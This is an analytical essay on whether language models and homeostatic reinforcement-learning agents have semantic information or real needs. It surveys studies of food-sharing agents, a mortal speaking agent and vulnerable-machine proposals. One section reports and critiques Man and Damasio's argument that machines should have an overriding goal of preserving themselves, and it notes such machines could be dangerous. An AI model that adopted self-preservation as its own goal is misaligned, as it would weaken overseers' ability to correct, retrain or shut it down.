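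In practice, a study that measures viability can easily still depend on an external goal. Lekić, Zoofaghari and colleagues (2025), in *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory*, used the measure to plan chemotherapy. In their model the system is a cancer cell, and semantic information is the smallest flow of information at which the cell's viability is as *low* as the treatment can make it. They found that releasing more than about 2,909 drug particles per second hardly reduced viability further, which could help with choosing a dose. But the doctor sets the standard of success, and the cell's survival counts as failure, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert's objection to goals assigned from outside applies in full.

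Defining viability as low entropy avoids having to name a goal, but a system can have low entropy without being alive. Suppose our three-bit forager has 64 equally likely living states and one dead state. With the food bit, it would always live and have an entropy of 6 bits. Without the food bit, its entropy would be only 4 bits, so knowing where the food was would count as harmful.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert answer that real organisms have vastly more ways of being dead than alive. They cite an estimate that only about one in 2^46,000,000 possible arrangements of an *E. coli* cell's atoms is alive. This implies that a cell with very high entropy is almost certainly dead, but not that a cell with low entropy is alive. They accept this, and note that low entropy doesn't preserve a system's identity either, since a rhinoceros and a human both have it. A researcher could instead measure the probability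 that the system is in one of its living states, but would first have to identify those states, which is extremely difficult even for *E. coli*.

### Scrambling a language model

To apply the test to a language model, we first have to decide what scrambling would mean. The test changes a system's surroundings and leaves the system itself as it was, so we can imagine many worlds with different facts, such as which city is the capital of France and which berries are poisonous. Each world has a model trained on its own texts. Scrambling moves every model to a randomly chosen world, where many of its answers will be false, just as it moves the bird to a strange forest. Birds in different forests already exist, but all actual language models come from one world, so the researcher has to invent the others and decide how much they differ.

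The result then depends on what we take the system to be.

| The system | What counts as continuing to exist | Timescale | What scrambling would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored file of adjustable numbers | The numbers stay intact | An hour | Nothing |
| The program running on a company's servers | It keeps running | An hour | Almost nothing |
| The model as a product | The company keeps offering it | A year | Possibly a great deal |

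The stored file is like the rock, because a disk preserves a false statement about France as well as a true one. The running program is more like the hurricane, because it needs a constant supply of electricity but will run equally well in any world that provides it. Whether we treat the model as the file or as the running program, it could track the world in great detail and have no semantic information.

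A company might well withdraw a model that kept giving false answers, though, so the model's survival as a product seems to depend on what it has learned. Even then, the measure would count only the information that affects whether the model is withdrawn. If no customer ever noticed its mistakes about medieval farming, its knowledge of the subject would not count, just as the colour of the stone did not count for the forager. The measure also excludes what people know about prime numbers if that knowledge makes no difference to their survival.

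Entropy gives odd results as a measure of viability here. If the company archives a withdrawn model, the file stays intact. If it overwrites the file with zeros, every withdrawn model ends up in the same blank state, which has zero entropy and therefore the highest possible viability. If it overwrites the file with random digits, the entropy is about 1.1 trillion bits for a 140-gigabyte model such as Chinchilla. The value assigned to the model's knowledge would then depend on how the company wiped the disk.

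We can avoid this by measuring how likely the model is to stay in service. Its information about the world would then have a positive value, and some of it would be semantic by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition. But whether the language model has any semantic information depends on which measure we choose, whereas changing the measure of survival for the foragers did not move the threshold.

The fact that people decide whether to keep the product isn't enough reason to reject its claim. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention patients with an artificial pancreas, a device that monitors their blood sugar and gives them insulin when they need it. These patients survive partly because something outside them monitors them, but nobody would deny that their survival is their own.

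A better objection is that the same reasoning applies to a printed atlas. Libraries keep atlases that match the world and discard those that don't. If someone moved each atlas to a world with different coastlines, librarians would soon send most of them to be pulped, and pulp has higher entropy than a book. The atlas's information about coastlines therefore helps it survive, so the test would count some of that information as semantic. But a map is a standard example of derived meaning, so the test has picked out information that is meaningful to readers when it was supposed to find information that is meaningful to the system itself.

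Kolchinsky and Wolpert could reply that they are mainly interested in autonomous agents, which they describe as actively maintaining themselves. The library maintains the atlas and the company maintains the model, whereas a patient with an artificial pancreas still digests food and replaces cells. This is a good reason to treat the patient differently. But the formal definition, which they designed to cover any physical system, doesn't require active self-maintenance, and comparing viability before and after a scramble doesn't show what maintains the system.

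They do suggest looking for agents by trying different boundaries and timescales to see which give the most semantic information. For a language model, the best boundary might well enclose the whole company, which buys electricity and repairs the servers with the money its customers pay. The company would then be the agent that needs accurate information to survive, and the model would be a part it can replace.

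## Artificial agents with built-in needs

A language model does nothing to keep itself in service, so its company has to maintain it. Some researchers build agents that have to keep an internal quantity, such as energy, within bounds. If any existing machines have a stake in what happens to them, these agents are good candidates.

### Reward as the reduction of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a theory of how animals learn to look after their bodies. Each quantity that a body regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar, has an ideal value called its set point. The drive, *D*, measures how far the body is from its set points. An action is rewarding if it reduces the drive:

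*r* = β(*D* before − *D* after)

β is a positive number that sets the scale. Suppose β is 1 and a hungry animal eats three meals, which take its drive from 10 to 6, then to 3, then to 0. The rewards are 4, 3 and 3, which add up to 10, the total fall in drive. A fourth meal would take the animal past its set point, so its drive would rise and the reward would be negative.

The sum of the rewards depends only on where the drive starts and ends. If the drive went from 10 up to 15, then to 3 and 0, the rewards would be −5, 12 and 3, which also add up to 10, even though a drive of 15 might have killed the animal. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, the safe route totals 4 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 9.13 and the dangerous one −5 + 10.8 + 2.43 = 8.23. They prove that, with discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest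 to its set points over time.

The theory also explains how animals can act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received a cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent using the drive formula learned the same early response.

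When a body has several needs, the formula combines them into one distance. If one animal's hunger is 3 and its thirst is 4, its straight-line distance from the set points is 5. The distance is also 5 for a second animal with hunger 0 and thirst 5, although that animal may be closer to dying of thirst. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that an agent has to keep its needs separate, since relief from overheating can't make up for suffocation.

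In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides what earns reward. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, say that the homeostatic version doesn't rely on a reward system defined outside the agent's body. That description fits an animal, whose chemistry determines which temperatures it can survive. In a program, the designer chooses the variable, how fast it falls, its set point and how to measure the distance between them. The drive formula is still a reward function written by a person, and making β negative would teach the agent to starve. This is why Kiefer, who blames reward hacking on machines' lack of motives, doesn't think rewards based on internal needs solve the problem.

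*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) defines an agent's reward as its task reward minus λ times a penalty for straying from its healthy range. The designer sets λ. Candia-Rivera suggests that this formula may stop success at the task from making up for a collapse inside the agent. But a large enough task reward would outweigh the penalty, and a designer who set λ to 0 would remove the need from the reward.

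### Two agents and one source of food

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) uses the drive formula to study when agents share food. Its simplest simulation copies an experiment with capuchin monkeys. Only one of the two agents, the possessor, can reach food. At each step, it either eats the food or passes it to the other agent, the partner. Each agent has high or low energy. High energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 at each step and stays low until the agent eats.

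Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor. One responded only to its own energy. Another could also observe its partner's energy. In a third, they coupled the two agents by adding half the partner's drive to the possessor's own:

*D* = *D* of possessor + 0.5 × *D* of partner

The fourth kind had the coupling and could also observe its partner. Only possessors with the coupling learned to share. They passed food often and indiscriminately if they couldn't see their partner's energy, and more selectively if they could.

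A second simulation, in which the possessor carries food along a row of five positions, shows why observing was not enough. Here energy is a number with a set point of 0, and the drive is its square. Suppose the possessor's energy is −0.2, the partner's is −0.6, and a meal adds 0.1. If we ignore the small amount of energy used at each step, eating reduces the possessor's drive from 0.04 to 0.01, a fall of 0.03. Passing the food reduces the partner's drive from 0.36 to 0.25, a fall of 0.11. Without coupling, the possessor gets no reward for passing. With coupling, the designers make the partner's hunger part of the possessor's reward, so passing earns it half of 0.11, or 0.055. This is more than it gets from eating, so it shares.

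In a harder version, the possessor had to infer its partner's energy from a simulated facial expression. Both agents produced expressions in the same way, so the possessor could learn to read its partner's by studying its own. Pairs lasted about 350 steps on average when the possessor only observed its partner this way, 2,147 steps with coupling, and up to 2,812 with both. An agent that starts at its set point and never eats reaches the lower limit in about 333 steps, so the partners that were only observed had probably received very little food.

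The partner's starvation also ended the simulation for the possessor, yet possessors without coupling did nothing to prevent it. A possible explanation is that these agents learned to avoid hunger, but their reward gave them almost no reason to avoid death. Under the drive formula, an agent that gets hungry and then eats loses some reward and gains about the same amount back, so a long life earns it little more than a short one. As Yoshida and Man describe the reward, it also includes no penalty for the simulation ending.

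An unmet need has different effects in different simulations. In the two described so far, low energy doesn't weaken the agent, but the simulation restarts after either agent has had low energy for ten steps, or when either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. In a third simulation, both agents can roam an open field, and an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until its partner feeds it. This version fits Yoshida and Man's definition of a vulnerable body, in which a poor internal state makes it harder for the agent to improve that state. If either agent's energy falls below −1, the simulation ends.

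Yoshida and Man chose all these limits. The neural network that controls the agents remains after every agent's death during training and learns from it. In the open field, a single network controls both agents, so when one agent lets the other starve, the same network is controlling the one that starves.

### Speaking to slow a decline

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, built an agent whose life doesn't restart. Its health begins at 350 and can only fall, and when it reaches zero the agent's life is over. In each encounter a simulated partner asks the agent for something, politely or in a businesslike way. The agent then does one of four things:

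- It refuses silently, which costs no health.
- It refuses but appeals for protection, at a base cost of 0.25.
- It answers and appeals for protection, at a base cost of 1.75.
- It answers and proposes protection as a fair exchange, also at a base cost of 1.75.

Every encounter also includes four rounds of ageing, each with a base cost of 1, unless the partner responds by protecting the agent. Damage grows as health falls:

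*damage* = *base cost* × (2 − *health*/350)

There is also some random variation. At full health, an agent loses about 4 points if it stays silent in an encounter, while if it answers it loses 1.75 points with protection and 5.75 without. At half health, each of these losses is one and a half times as large. An agent that never spoke would live for about 60 encounters. Because protection prevents 4 points of base damage, answering is better than silence if the chance of protection is above about 44%.

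Chen and Chen define the agent's drive as the amount of expected life it has lost, so its reward is the change in how long it can expect to live. Since health never recovers, every reward is negative, and the best action is the one that shortens its expected life the least.

The agent has to learn which way of speaking gets it protected. Some agents had partners who usually protected them if the agents answered polite requests with an appeal and businesslike requests with an offer of exchange. Other agents had partners with the opposite habits. After 60 encounters, the two groups had learned opposite responses, which they also used with new requests and new partners. When Chen and Chen shuffled the records of which style had gone with which outcome, the learned preference disappeared. This is good evidence that the agent tracks how its partners behave.

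Using the style of requests and the identity of its partners helped the agent survive only about 1.5 encounters longer than a version that ignored both, a gain of between 5% and 6%. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test, at least some of this information should count as semantic. The agent's own health affected its choices only slightly. When Chen and Chen changed an agent from having 50 encounters left to having one, its use of its current health shifted about 5% of the probability from some actions to others.

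The agent's use of language is also very limited. It chooses among four acts, and a separate program supplies fixed wording. The agent represents the style of a request but not its content. The experiment therefore shows how the style of a request can matter to an agent's survival, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent understands what people say to it.

Chen and Chen compared three groups of agents to find out what mortality added. In the first group, damage lasted. In the second, they restored each agent's health after every encounter, and in the third, health never changed. The right words made protection about 30 percentage points more likely in all three groups, but only the first group started the next encounter in better health as a result. This result was inevitable, because restoring an agent's health removes any difference between the effects of a good choice and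 a bad one. The comparison confirms that the program works as intended, but it isn't independent evidence that mortality gives words meaning.

Declining health makes later damage worse, but an agent with one point of health can still do everything it could with 350, including reading requests, remembering partners and choosing any of the four actions. Chen and Chen defined zero health as death. They also saved copies of each adult agent and ran several futures from the same copy, so an agent could die in one future and continue in another.

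### From an energy label to self-repair

Adding a variable called "energy" to a program doesn't give the program a need for energy. *Generative models of living development* (Yin and Wu, 2026) says that a variable should meet stricter conditions before we treat it as a real concern of an artificial system. It should help to maintain the system's working organisation and affect many kinds of action. Disturbing it should leave the system vulnerable, and the system's history should be able to change it. In the simulation modelled on the monkeys, energy affects the reward and determines when the run ends, but it does nothing to keep the agent working.

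A variable affects an agent more when losing it makes the agent work less well. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, call an agent sensitive to a state of its environment if that state changes how the agent senses, chooses or acts. They imagine a simulated agent that must collect a resource to keep its eyesight sharp. The agents in the open field are sensitive to their energy because they can't move without enough of it.

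*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) describes a clearer example, a network that classifies handwritten digits. Taking in a digit from 0 to 4 lowers the network's learning rate, which is how much it adjusts itself after each example, and taking in a digit from 5 to 9 raises it. At regular intervals the network tests whether the change would improve its accuracy on recent digits, and accepts or rejects the digit accordingly. A wrong classification can therefore leave it with a learning rate that makes later classifications worse. The designers chose each digit's effect, but the learning rate is part of how the network works.

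When Man and colleagues kept swapping the labels of pairs of digits, this network continued to learn even when the swaps were frequent enough to reduce an ordinary network almost to guessing. The ordinary network did slightly better when the labels stayed the same. It had a fixed learning rate, and Man and colleagues didn't compare their design with standard methods that adjust the rate. The result shows that self-regulation can help, but it doesn't show that vulnerability caused the improvement.

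An organisation that makes and repairs its own parts goes further. The digit network can spoil its own learning rate, but it doesn't produce its connections or the chip that runs it. Even a physical machine that can run short of energy may not make or repair its own parts. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) discusses the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery is low. If the battery runs out, the robot stops but its parts stay intact, whereas a cell without energy falls apart.

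| System | Effect of an unmet need | Can the shortage impair the agent's functioning? | Who or what sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-sharing pair in a cage or a row | The drive rises | No, until the simulation ends | A rule written by researchers |
| Food-sharing pair in an open field | The agent stops moving | Yes | A rule written by researchers |
| Mortal speaking agent | Damage speeds up | No, until health reaches zero | A rule written by researchers |
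| Digit network | The learning rate suits the task badly | Yes | No death, only worse learning |
| Roomba | The robot stops | Yes | The battery and motors |
| Bacterium | The cell can't replace its parts | Yes | The cell's own chemistry |

Chen and Chen count the food-sharing agents as precarious because running out of energy ends the episode. Christov-Moore and colleagues use a stricter standard for mortality, which requires that the agent can't continue and nobody restores it, rather than that the program resets it. The food-sharing agents don't meet this standard. Chen and Chen's agent does within its simulated world, though they acknowledge that its body is simulated and that it doesn't produce itself.

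### The case for vulnerable machines

In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argued for building vulnerable machines in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. They object that the common definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals, leaves open whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent agent should have an overriding goal of its own, to preserve itself. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes their complaint that "today's robots lack feelings". They say this is because robots aren't designed to have any picture of their own condition that they could experience. They propose machines that regulate themselves as living things do, guided by an artificial equivalent of feeling.

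In a later paper, Man and colleagues add that data from the senses become meaningful when they are connected to keeping the sensing system intact. On this view, a robot could learn that a surface is hot without the heat mattering to it, but if heat could destroy its sensors, the reading would also be a warning. They also argue, on practical grounds, that a machine harmed by its own mistakes has a reason to notice when old rules stop working in a changing world.

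Machines that try to preserve themselves could be dangerous. Man and Damasio suggest giving them more feelings, so that they can understand the self-interest of others and feel empathy. The food-sharing experiments show that empathy won't arise automatically. Agents that had food and could see their partner's hunger still let it starve, and they shared only when the designers coupled the two agents' drives.

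Christov-Moore and colleagues, who include Damasio, are more hopeful. They think vulnerable agents could come to care for others because living partners keep more options open. Their proposed agents try to maximise their influence over what happens next, which they would lose by dying. Such an agent would have a reason to keep a partner alive if the partner's death would also kill it. Yoshida and Man's agents had no such reason, so their selfishness isn't good evidence against the proposal.

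### Is a simulated need a need?

On the enactive view, which grew out of Varela's and Di Paolo's work, things have meaning for a living system because it has to keep itself going. Someone who holds this view can object that simulated agents have no needs, since a system that needs something will fail without it. When the mortal agent's health falls to zero, an instruction in the program stops it, but the computer runs as well as before and the program is intact. Candia-Rivera similarly says that designers impose the objectives of artificial agents from outside, and that talk of their motivation is ultimately metaphorical.

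Functionalists reply that a need depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. An artificial heart meets the body's need for circulation although it contains no muscle. If a simulated agent breaks down when it loses a certain state, and it acts to prevent that loss, then the state plays the same part for the agent as sugar does for a bacterium. Solms and colleagues make this claim for a virtual agent that has to satisfy three competing needs. They say it has a stake in being right because a wrong inference about its needs "moves [it] toward its own oblivion", whereas a language model's mistakes do not affect its survival.

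They also cite the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks consciousness depends on biology but accepts that robots could have "real though non-biological forms of homeostasis". But Seth was discussing physical robots that need energy and could be damaged, so his concession doesn't cover an agent in a virtual world.

The functionalist principle is plausible, but it doesn't show that existing simulated agents have needs. Sugar helps a bacterium make the enzymes and membranes that keep it alive. The mortal agent's health doesn't make or repair anything, and the processes that choose its actions work equally well whether its health is high or low. So even if the same organisation in another medium would be enough for needs, this agent doesn't have it. A functionalist could accept that and still think a better simulated agent would have needs.

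Egbert's simulated cells come closer, because their catalyst helps to produce more of itself. The two sides disagree about whether the system is the simulated cell, which the catalyst keeps going, or the physical process in the computer, which depends on an electricity supply and people to maintain the hardware. An enactivist can add that a programmer could change the simulated chemistry at any time. But a bacterium doesn't set the laws of its chemistry either, so rules set from outside can't be enough to rule out a need.

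### What could count as evidence

A useful experiment would be to remove the rule that defines death. If the agent then carries on as before, its death was only an instruction to stop, which supports the enactive objection. If it still breaks down because its working parts depend on what it has lost, the functionalist has a much better case. The mortal agent would probably carry on, since nothing else in the program depends on its health being above zero.

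Researchers could also expose an agent to a danger that nobody had linked to its energy or health. A robot might learn to avoid damp rooms because damp was corroding its joints, even though its designers had never penalized it for entering them. That would suggest its standard of success came partly from its own condition. If it ignored the damage until someone added a penalty, the standard would still seem to be the designer's.

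A more direct test of whether the medium matters would compare a self-repairing robot with a detailed simulation of it. Researchers could damage both in the same ways, including ways they hadn't planned for when they built the simulation. If the two kept recovering and failing alike, enactivists would have to explain what the physical machine had that the simulation lacked. If the simulation matched the robot only after programmers had added each new kind of damage, that would support the view that real vulnerability is more open-ended than a simulated need. As a step in this direction, Chen and Chen propose giving their agent a low-risk physical body that can suffer some irreversible damage.

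Solms and colleagues suggest looking at where an agent chooses to spend its time. Animals return to places where they have received drugs such as cocaine, although the drugs don't nourish them, and many scientists take this as a sign of feeling. Solms and colleagues report that their agent can behave similarly. But any program that learns from reward can learn to return to where it was rewarded, even if it has no needs, so this behaviour gives little support to either side.
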